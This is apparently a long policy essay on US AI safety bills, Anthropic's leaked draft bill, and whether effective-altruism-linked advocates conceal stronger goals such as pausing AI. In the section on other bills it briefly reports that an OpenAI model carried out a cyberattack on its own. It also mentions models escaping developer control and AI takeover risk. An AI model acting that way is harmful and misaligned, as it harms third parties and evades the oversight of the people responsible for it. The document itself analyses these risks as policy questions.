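New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who wrote it, presented it as a bill that applied lessons from SB 1047's failure. Gounardes stressed that it would not chill innovation by start-ups or academics. The bill did not require a kill switch.

But RAISE kept SB 1047's strongest provision, which barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Someone who heard only that RAISE was lighter than SB 1047 might not have guessed that the state could still punish a company for releasing a model.

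Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law still gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident. It takes effect in January 2027.

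EA-linked organisations disagreed about RAISE. AI safety researchers commented on drafts, and Bores spoke at an event run by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded. Encode campaigned for the bill, but Anthropic complained publicly that key definitions were too broad or unclear for companies to know how to comply. Critics who treat Anthropic and the safety groups as one lobby have trouble explaining this dispute.

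### Who introduced the FRONTIER Act

News reports credit the federal FRONTIER Act to different people, mainly because its text and backers changed during 2026.

The text began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft of 4 June led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Mollenkamp lists four other House members who joined them. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, among its five original cosponsors. Trahan later put forward a revised version without Obernolte. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The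 strongest AI bills yet*, report that, as of December, she was still talking to him and no Republican backed the new version.

Obernolte accurately described the July bill's purpose and most of its contents. He said it would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk". The bill set duties for developers according to their size, including risk-management plans, outside audits and reports of serious incidents. Licensed private evaluators, called independent verification organisations, would assess the developers.

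The sponsors were vaguer about preemption, which means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. In an opinion article quoted in Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), they promised "one national standard" in place of protections that existed "only in a handful of states", which sounds like extending those protections to everyone. But the June draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three existing state laws on frontier developers, in California, New York and Illinois. Californians could have lost part of their state's law, SB 53, and received a federal rule that was stronger in some respects and weaker in others.

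Supporters also spoke of "federalizing" the state laws, according to a coalition letter to the Senate majority leader published by Check My Ads, a group that monitors online advertising. The coalition argued that companies would claim nearly any state AI law regulated "development", so states would give up rather than pay for years of litigation. This fear was reasonable for the June draft but applies less to the July bill, which expressly left child-safety laws and some others in place.

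"Federalizing" is the clearest case of softened language in any of these bills, and it favoured companies that wanted fewer state rules. Lawyers close to effective altruism were among those who objected. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. He works at LawAI, a think tank that began in the movement as the Legal Priorities Project. Other people worried about AI risk were more enthusiastic. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a forum post written after a week of reading all 269 pages with Anthropic's model Fable, judges it the best-drafted federal AI bill so far.

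Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place. It sets no binding federal safety standards, but a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models. The revision could therefore delay a release, but it does not limit how fast a company develops its next model.

### The SAFE AI Act, line by line

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act could slow development as well as block releases. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. The table compares phrases from the November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), with the provisions Hashim and his colleagues found in the draft.

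| The announcement | The draft | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| "safety frameworks, incident reporting, and increased transparency" | Models must also meet safety standards that the government sets | Understated |
| "an outside set of eyes to check their work" | Government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before release and before internal use | Understated |
| "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" | The commerce secretary can issue emergency orders to halt a model and can block the release of one that seems unacceptably dangerous | Clear about emergencies, less so about ordinary releases |
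| "civil penalties for violations" | Developers are also liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties | Incomplete |
| "a floor – not a ceiling" | States may keep or pass stronger laws | Accurate |
| "built to adapt as the technology changes" | A federal agency can make companies limit how fast capabilities grow | Very vague |

The last row matters most. The draft lets the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI can also limit the inputs to development, for example by allowing a company to train its next model with no more than twice the computing power of the last one. Another clause lets it demand "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.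 A voter who read only that the bill was "built to adapt" would not have expected these powers.

Maloy also described a weaker requirement than the one in the draft. She said companies should show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Under the draft, testing starts earlier, before a company's own staff can use a new model. The difference is large for companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI, whose researchers use unreleased models to build the next ones.

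Even so, this is weak evidence that the sponsors concealed anything, because they openly promoted the bill as far-reaching. The announcement linked to the outline and called the legislation "sweeping" in its title. It came out two weeks before the draft, while the sponsors were still asking for comments. Their release on the draft, carried by Targeted News Service, described the bill as the "boldest, most comprehensive legislation to date".

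EA-linked supporters drew attention to the powers that the announcement had left out. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, once ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Two days after the draft appeared, he and his colleagues told readers that its most important feature was that it tackled "pacing", meaning limits on the speed of AI development. His background is a reason to read his praise for the bill sceptically, but he was publicising a provision that people hiding their aims would have wanted to keep quiet.

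There is little evidence about who wrote the SAFE AI Act. The announcement names no outside organisation as an author or supporter, and Beyer said only that the sponsors were seeking advice from "experts and safety leaders", who probably include some people from EA-linked groups. It would be wrong to call the Act an effective altruist bill on this evidence. Its sponsors could settle the question by publishing a list of the people who sent them draft language.

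Such a list would also help the movement's own members. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (2026), by the forum writer ethanelasky, describes private talks with people involved in writing federal AI bills. One idea he heard was to disqualify evaluators that take money from funders tied to AI companies. He thought this might exclude every group that Coefficient Giving funds, because Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The talks were confidential, so nobody can check his account, but if it is right, some people drafting these bills see EA money as a problem.

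### Bills that announce their ambitions

Several other proposals state their strongest power in the title or the first paragraph. House members unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the first FRONTIER Act, after an OpenAI model had carried out a cyberattack on its own. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the bill would, as its name suggests, let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

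The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. This is a licensing system, the kind of rule critics suspect more modest bills will lead to. Schiff's office announced it as a "major AI safety package" with "guardrails", much softer terms than "licensing", but anyone can read the requirement in the bill.

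Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, promising in the headline of their press release a new federal agency to ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and a pause in advanced AI development. In November, before the SAFE AI Act's draft appeared, ethanelasky called their proposal the only federal one much more ambitious than the rest. Sanders and Casar come from the left wing of American politics, not from effective altruism, so support for a ban doesn't identify someone as a member of the movement.

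S. 2938, a Senate bill proposed in 2025 by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is even more explicit in places. It would create a federal testing programme that companies would have to join before deploying advanced AI systems. According to the text reproduced by Congress.wiki, the programme would help Congress judge whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity". The bill also calls for options to manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Neither senator belongs to the movement, but they put fears of extinction directly into proposed legislation.

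The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group that came out of the AI safety community, had tried the same approach the year before. In April 2024 it published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created a new federal agency, required permits for the most powerful systems and given officials emergency powers to halt dangerous ones. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *RTFB*, the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, said openly that the government "must be prepared to intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency".

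No member of Congress introduced the bill, and the group closed in 2025 when its money ran out. Other advocates may have concluded that asking for less works better. That would give them a motive to conceal stronger aims, but also an honest reason to settle for a weaker law, and SB 53 is equally consistent with both.

### Why the text cannot settle claims about later goals

A bill's text shows what the government could do if the bill passed, but not what its backers plan to ask for afterwards. For example, SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, which is sensible for a law about a fast-moving technology. The same requirement would also suit someone who hoped to widen the law a little each year until it covered every AI company in the state.

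A clause that delegates power to an agency gives somewhat more information, because it allows stronger rules without another vote. For example, CAISI could later use the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth to hold companies to a very slow pace. But such a clause reveals only an ambition already in the bill, not whether the sponsors would be satisfied with it or would next want a permanent ban.

Some backers say openly that they want more. LawAI wrote that a version of the June draft with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Ethanelasky urges safety advocates to have an ambitious bill ready in case a large AI accident creates the political will to pass it, a strategy he compares to the passage of the PATRIOT Act. The comparison will alarm anyone who thinks Congress passed that act too hastily after the September 11 attacks, but he made it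 on a public forum.

Opponents of strict rules also use general language to ask for broad powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a "national policy framework" for AI that would override state laws. "National framework" sounds as harmless as "transparency", and a voter can't tell from the phrase whether the federal rules would be strong, weak or almost absent.

### Anthropic's draft bill

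On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is unusually useful evidence because outsiders can compare it with what the company told the public.

Anthropic had publicly asked for strong rules. In June, it told Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). It also called for independent safety tests of the most powerful models.

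The private draft required independent evaluators, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department and could certify themselves. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

The government would have found it hard to act on such a report. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and it had to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft barred every other agency from suspending a model.

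Suppose an evaluator found that a new model could probably help a skilled terrorist make a pathogen, but no terrorist was known to be trying. The danger would be serious and foreseeable, but a court might still decide it was not imminent, and the model would stay on sale.

Anthropic's draft bill would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the first FRONTIER Act would have overridden much the same state laws on frontier AI. But Anthropic's draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would also have barred the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

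Safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it required the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the company and its users, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI auditing, said a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

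Hashim acknowledged that the draft improved on the first FRONTIER Act in some ways. It had good rules on companies' security and covered containment failures and the risks of AI systems doing AI research. But these provisions would have been much less useful if the government could rarely act when they failed.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the criticism within days in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said Anthropic had always wanted preemption to be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He admitted that the draft's wording was "not precise enough". He said the company would rewrite it to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a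 model. He also said Anthropic had copied the damage thresholds from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them.

Cimino's answer on blocking models was less convincing. He compared the court procedure to emergency powers over dangerous workplaces and chemicals, and said the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that an ordinary workplace hazard does limited damage, while an AI system that escapes human control might do irreversible damage. He wanted the government to halt a model first and argue in court afterwards. He also pointed out that federal workplace law already lets a judge issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz's approach would make it easier for officials to abuse the power, but a quick court appeal could limit that.

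The affair partly fits the charge of undisclosed end goals. Critics accuse EA-linked groups of asking for modest laws in public while wanting strict ones, but Anthropic had asked for a rigorous law in public and circulated a weak one in private. Cimino also said the draft left out some of what the company would "ultimately like to see passed into law", partly because its ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. A lawmaker who received the draft in September could not have known about these omissions from its text.

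In December Dario Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked Anthropic to turn its policy ideas into legal language, and that his team had gone further than he intended. He had not read the draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If that is true, the draft is poor evidence of his own aims, though it is still good evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists were prepared to accept. A chief executive who regularly warns about catastrophic AI risks should have read it before it went to Congress.

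## Policy goals in strategy documents and surveys

Strategy documents and surveys sometimes show what a bill's backers would ask for next, which the bill's text does not. Funders and advocates linked to effective altruism have published many of both. Most of these funders and advocates support modest rules such as testing and incident reports, but they disagree widely about how much further the law should go.

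### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a list of laws he favoured and guessed would reduce existential risk from AI (Muehlhauser 2023).

Several of the ideas were mild. AI companies would guard their models against theft, report serious incidents as airlines do, and run safety tests, some conducted by an independent auditor. The government would fund research on alignment and computer security, clarify when developers are liable for harm, and let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

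Other proposals would give officials great power over the industry. A company would need a licence to develop a frontier model, and anyone accumulating a large number of advanced chips would need one too. Officials would track those chips and control exports of the most capable models. They would also be able to shut down large computing clusters and training runs quickly. The chips would have security features, possibly including a remote off switch.

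Muehlhauser hedged the list heavily. He wrote that the opinions were his own, not those of Open Philanthropy or Anthropic, on whose board he then sat without pay or shares. None of the ideas was original to him, and he thought any of them might do more harm than good. He also thought the United States generally over-regulates.

The passage that best supports the critics is a footnote in which Muehlhauser says he had not prioritised laws whose only effect would be to slow AI, such as one denying AI companies the "fair use" defence in copyright cases. He thought it more important to create the ability to slow AI during "the most dangerous period", which he placed in the future, and he expected most of his twelve ideas to help with that. For example, officials would at first use a register of advanced chips only to see who could train a dangerous model. If Congress later capped the size of training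 runs, they could use the same register to enforce the cap.

So a senior employee of the funder did see rules made now as groundwork for slowing AI later, but he hardly concealed it. The list appeared on the funder's own website and explicitly proposed licensing. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted it that month as *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), and a member of the movement copied the full text to the effective altruism forum as *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*.

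Some of the ideas have since appeared in separate bills. California's SB 53 requires incident reports, SB 1047 would have required a way to shut down models, and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before release. Muehlhauser was collecting proposals that many people were already discussing, though someone who suspects a plan could read his list as its outline. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed licensing to a Senate subcommittee only a month after the list appeared.

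### Coefficient Giving's public pages and its strategy

Muehlhauser had been much less sure in 2020. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* said that staff often couldn't tell whether achieving a given policy goal would be good or bad for society in the long run. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, quotes his example from that year, in which tighter regulation in America and Europe might either reduce catastrophic risk or give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Because staff were this unsure whether regulation would help, the foundation concentrated on research, new institutions and training, and was not following a secret legislative plan.

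By 2025 the foundation's leaders were more specific about their goals. Berger and Oehlsen describe three: making AI's abilities and risks more visible, developing safeguards, and increasing the number of people and institutions able to respond. Under safeguards, they praise proposals to make large developers adopt safety practices, naming SB 53 and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would have set up a federal office to review the most powerful models before release.

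Coefficient Giving writes for several audiences, so its documents can be compared with one another. Its fund page, *Navigating Transformative AI*, introduces the programme to donors and the general public, and its 2026 update reports progress to the same readers. The essay by Berger and Oehlsen explains the strategy at length. The *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, listed for applicants what Coefficient would fund.

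| Subject | Public pages | Strategy documents |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of harm | "misuse, accidents, loss of control, and other problems" | Governance projects must be relevant to catastrophic risk |
| Rules on everyday harms | The 2026 update doesn't discuss them | Berger and Oehlsen often find them "overly restrictive" |
| Particular laws | The 2026 update names none | Berger and Oehlsen name SB 53 and the Senate bill |
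| Slowing AI | The 2026 update takes no position | Muehlhauser, speaking for himself, wanted the ability to do it later |

The difference over everyday harms matters most to possible allies. Berger and Oehlsen write that they are "typically skeptical" of regulation that wouldn't reduce the worst risks. A civil rights group joining a coalition with one of Coefficient's grantees would want to know that Coefficient, the grantee's main funder, might regard a law on biased hiring software as a burden with little benefit. This view isn't hidden, since the essay is on Coefficient's website, but the phrase "and other problems" would not lead the group to expect it.

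Coefficient also gave its AI programme a softer name in October 2025, changing it from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explained that people had mistaken the foundation for an opponent of technology, and said that the "vast majority" of the work would still aim to reduce catastrophic risk and that no priorities had changed. The new name makes it less clear to outsiders what the programme funds, but an organisation trying to disguise its purpose would not normally announce that the purpose is unchanged.

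Coefficient's silence about slowing AI is harder to excuse. Coefficient Giving's 2026 update reports that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and that one of its teams works solely on what to do if they are right. It says the world isn't ready, but not whether governments should make AI companies slow down, although Dustin Moskovitz, its main donor, has said publicly that they should. The staff may disagree about this, as the request for proposals says they do "on many points". If so, a foundation committing over $1 billion this year to making AI safe could at least describe the disagreement.

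### Treaties, bans and smaller requests

Other groups state exactly where they want AI development to stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty on its website in November 2025. The United States, China and other signatories would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53. They would also keep any cluster more powerful than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips in monitored facilities and restrict research that might get around the limits. The halt would last until people knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

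ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed preventing anyone from building it for at least 20 years. More than 100 British parliamentarians have signed a ControlAI statement that warns that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, but requests only "binding regulation" of the most powerful systems. A parliamentarian could sign that without wanting a ban, but ControlAI campaigns so openly against superintelligence that a signatory could hardly miss its aim.

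PauseAI puts its demand in its name. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account of a gathering of its volunteers, describes sign-making, lobbying training, meetings and a protest. The group's strategy includes campaigning for a treaty and shifting the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable. PauseAI asks for a great deal partly so that other people's proposals will seem less extreme, which is the opposite of the tactic critics allege, asking for a small law while wanting a large one.

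Some groups ask for much less. The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, campaigns for published safety plans and whistleblower protection. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, is also cautious about policy. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh on the group's blog, makes only two recommendations, because many proposals that look good at first fail when he traces their effects through a scenario. Most of the group's employees tentatively agree with him. The post also tells hostile readers to wait a couple of months for a much fuller plan from the group, with "much juicer targets to criticize".

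In July 2026, staff from several rival AI companies signed a statement that falls between these positions. According to Fortune (2026), they did not ask any company to slow down yet, but asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" AI, particularly AI systems that design their own successors. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group in Washington, told Fortune that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". The statement's text supports his account, though he had reason to present the signatories as moderate because he co-founded Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism. The request made headlines this time, but it is much the same as one Muehlhauser put in a footnote in 2023, for the ability to slow AI later without necessarily slowing it now.

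### Public posts and restricted folders

In a LessWrong post published on 18 November 2026, ethanelasky advised keeping an ambitious bill ready for a crisis. This is a small example of an incremental strategy, in which modest laws come first and stronger ones later. He called most of the AI bills before Congress more modest than pacing or pausing. The post had only seven points and no comments, but it is unusually direct about method. He tells people who work on AI to find the staffer who handles technology for their own representative and bring a memo of half a page to three pages. He considers this a few hours' work.

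A staffer who received such a memo, for example about the rules for outside evaluators, would not learn from it that its author hoped for a much larger law after an accident. She could find out by searching for his name or asking him. The strategy is therefore public, but the memo does not disclose it to her. If she asked and he denied hoping for the larger law, his own post would show that the denial was false.

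She also keeps more control than the word "incremental" suggests. The ambitious text would need its own vote, and by then she would know about the crisis and could read the text. She would lose that control only if the modest law let an agency tighten the rules on its own.

Material that outsiders cannot freely read is a better reason for suspicion. In October and November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Rethink Priorities surveyed people it believed were knowledgeable about "longtermist AI governance". Open Philanthropy commissioned the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which went to 229 people and drew 107 replies. The researchers asked for each person's "theory of victory", meaning a plan for how humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI with good long-term results. They also asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals,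 how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, and when they expected transformative AI.

The public announcement of the survey in 2023 contained no results, though critics want answers to the questions it asked. To see the results, readers had to request access to a folder and follow a policy on sharing its contents. One of the researchers wrote on the survey's forum page that he had approved every request, generally within 24 hours. He later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed. He warned on the survey's Alignment Forum page that it might already seem odd, because ChatGPT had opened up policy options that few respondents could have expected.

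Abi Olvera, who has complained that some colleagues exaggerate their certainty of doom, helped Rethink Priorities compile a database of American policies that might reduce catastrophic risk from AI and be feasible within five to ten years. People working on AI policy relevant to existential risk could apply to see it, but approval was "not guaranteed". Everyone else could use a related public database run by another group.

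Critics could fairly complain that the survey's results were restricted, even briefly and loosely, because Open Philanthropy had commissioned the survey partly to decide what to fund and the results were likely to affect public policy. They could not make the same complaint about Muehlhauser's blog post. Restricting such material is common, however. Researchers in every field circulate rough lists before they are ready to defend them, and trade associations don't publish their internal polls.

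### What people in the field support

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports an almost complete consensus among survey respondents, but this result is less informative than it looks. The survey invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities, think tanks and nonprofits to rate 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). It ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, and 51 people (55%) replied.

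The average score was 1.39, and a majority agreed with every statement but one. About 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and allow outside audits. Respondents disagreed in only 4.5% of all ratings. Those from AI companies agreed more strongly than the rest, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia.

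The statement that drew the most disagreement was the one closest to a limit on the pace of AI progress. It was that companies should avoid "capabilities jumps", meaning they should not release models far more capable than any that already exist. About 16% of respondents disagreed and as many were neutral. Even in a group chosen for its expertise in AGI safety, limiting the pace of progress was more controversial than testing models.

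Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of the statements had increased agreement, and considered that "a feature, not a bug", because others could work out the details later. Two reviewers commissioned by the Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, rated the paper highly but were concerned about biased sampling and about the difference between agreeing with a practice in the abstract and carrying it out. The fight over Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026 supports the second concern. Nearly everyone in the field approved of outside audits, but many were furious that the bill would have let auditors certify themselves, which shows that consensus language hides disagreements from experts as well as from the public.

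None of this shows how many people in the field want AI development to stop. The few attempts to ask have been small or badly worded. A 2024 survey by Cameron Berg and colleagues asked alignment researchers about pausing or dramatically slowing AI progress in a single question. When a forum member objected, Berg replied that they had only wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace acceptable. Someone who wanted a treaty like MIRI's could therefore have given the same answer as someone who wanted companies to take twice as long.

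The same project surveyed about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. About 25% thought longtermist causes should be effective altruism's main focus, and about 45% did not. A researcher from Rethink Priorities disputed this picture in the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Rethink's larger surveys included more than 500 employees of the movement's organisations, who ranked AI and biosecurity above global poverty and animal welfare. The surveys partly measured different things, since Berg's team asked how "promising" each cause was and Rethink asked how much priority it should get. Both found many active members who did not put AI first, which makes it hard to attribute one AI policy to the whole movement.

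A more direct attempt came in 2025, when a member of the effective altruism forum invited readers to place themselves on a scale of 21 positions. It ran from accelerating superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. According to *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, 39 people voted:

- 5% wanted to accelerate AI at a safer American company
- 5% were neutral
- 31% wanted regulation short of a pause
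- 21% wanted a pause if a particular event happened or AI crossed a threshold
- 26% wanted some form of pause immediately
- 13% never wanted anyone to build AGI

Of the 39 voters, 23 favoured some kind of pause or permanent ban, but only 15 wanted it immediately. The voters were self-selected from a forum with thousands of users, so the percentages are very rough. In a companion poll on personal conduct, at least two-thirds of the 27 respondents thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some role, and about half of those would accept a job making AI more capable.

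The same poll on LessWrong, where the rationalist community gathers, drew about 30 voters, who could agree or disagree with each position separately. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* reports that the most popular position was an immediate pause, provided it was global. A pause by one country alone had almost no support, and voters strongly opposed never building AGI. Many of them would presumably oppose an American moratorium that left China free to continue, so it would be a mistake to read the headline result as support for shutting down the American AI industry.

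Effective altruism's funders may hold different views from the people who vote in forum polls. A commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* complained that "the vast majority of money, power and influence" in effective altruism was on the side of racing to superintelligence "safely". The poll's organiser cited his results in reply but agreed that forum users might not represent the powerful. By contrast, David Sacks accuses these funders of trying to stop AI.

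The newest survey dates from February 2026, when the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security questioned attendees before the meeting. One forum commenter identified the Centre for Effective Altruism as the host. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from the 59 attendees who agreed to publication and gives no response rate. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Half of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

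The organisers of the 2026 survey asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and government policy came near the top, while technical safety research came tenth of 14. The organisers did not ask about a pause, but one respondent wanted to add slowing or pausing AI as a separate category and give it "much more". In 2022, by contrast, Rethink Priorities was still trying to establish which policy goals were worth funding at all.

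The leaders' fears had also broadened. About 73% wanted more effort on the danger that people would use AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship. On balance they slightly favoured spending less on the risk of AI systems taking over by themselves, although those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. This makes it harder to accuse advocates of hiding their reasons. An advocate who tells a senator that AI could entrench a dictator is using an argument that most voters would understand, and she may well be giving her main reason.

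Critics in the comments thought the organisers had mostly invited people who already agreed with each other. One guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another said the survey might underrepresent several schools of thought, including those around MIRI, PauseAI and Anthropic. The organisers accepted that the group was selected for its concern about existential risk, but thought the memos and answers still showed a wide range of views.

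### Is there a common end goal?

The positions can be ordered by how much they would restrict AI development. The table leaves out people who want no new rules.

| Position | Support in writing |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Berger and Oehlsen, Muehlhauser, the Secure AI Project |
| Tests and outside audits | Muehlhauser, and 98% of those who answered Schuett and colleagues, as company practice |
| Licences to develop powerful models | Muehlhauser |
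| Government control of computing power | Muehlhauser, MIRI |
| A pause after a trigger | 8 of 39 voters on the effective altruism forum |
| A pause now | PauseAI, 10 of the 39 voters, and many LessWrong voters if it is global |
| A long or permanent ban | MIRI and ControlAI for superintelligence, 5 of the 39 voters for all AGI |

Support is broad for the measures at the top of the table and divided for those further down. People who want strong measures often oppose weak ones, so the rows are not simply steps in which each law makes the next one easier. Ethanelasky thinks some of the smaller bills might increase the chance of catastrophe. For instance, a law that licensed only certain evaluators could let AI companies avoid the most capable evaluators and still claim official approval. Advocates would have no reason to worry about this if they thought every modest bill was a step towards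 a ban.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with AI safety experts, also found more disagreement than outsiders might expect, even about whether the main danger is a takeover by AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. People who disagree about the danger will probably also disagree about what legislation would be enough to address it.

MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI share an end goal of an international halt before anyone builds superintelligence, and they say so openly. But the network that critics describe centres on Coefficient Giving and its grantees, not on these three groups. The documents show only that Coefficient wants to prevent catastrophes, supports transparency and safety requirements, and employs at least one senior person who wanted governments to be able to slow AI when it became most dangerous. The foundation itself has not said publicly whether it would want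 governments to use that power, or how soon.

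## Testimony from inside the movement

Insiders hear what advocates say to each other before meeting lawmakers, including things they may not be willing to write in documents or surveys. Since 2023, several insiders have complained publicly that colleagues soften or withhold what they believe about AI. Most of them want stronger action than the groups they criticise. Like the movement's opponents, they suspect that advocates are holding something back, but they want advocates to state their beliefs more forcefully.

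### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

In an October 2023 essay, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the London AI start-up Conjecture, described the reasoning they kept hearing when they discussed a pause in AI development with safety researchers, investors and politicians. People said that stopping progress towards AGI would be best, but that it was politically impossible, and that anyone who asked for it would lose credibility on more modest proposals. They therefore asked only for the modest proposals, while taking care never to say anything strictly false. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because it predictably gives listeners a false idea of what the speaker believes.

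Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a document in which an AI company says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will need before it builds stronger models. Anthropic had published one the month before. According to the essay, many safety researchers praised these policies loudly and said only in private that a saner world would stop AGI development at once. Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose organisation had promoted such policies, for his silence. As a result, they wrote, people kept telling them that they were in the minority even among those who feared AI.

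Advocates who stay silent about their views can do this kind of harm even when everything they say is true. Suppose ten experts brief a senator. Nine privately want a halt to AI development, but eight of them think it is hopeless, so they talk about testing instead. The senator concludes that only one expert in ten wants a halt, and the next person who asks for one sounds like a crank. The eight were right that a halt was unpopular, but that was partly because they had kept quiet about wanting one.

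Two of the most influential people in the field stated their views on a pause that same week. Christiano wrote that a global, well-enforced pause would reduce the risk more than even very good company policies would, but that the world was not united behind one. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote that he would have the world pause immediately if the decision were his. He was less sure about a partial pause that bound only some developers. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her.

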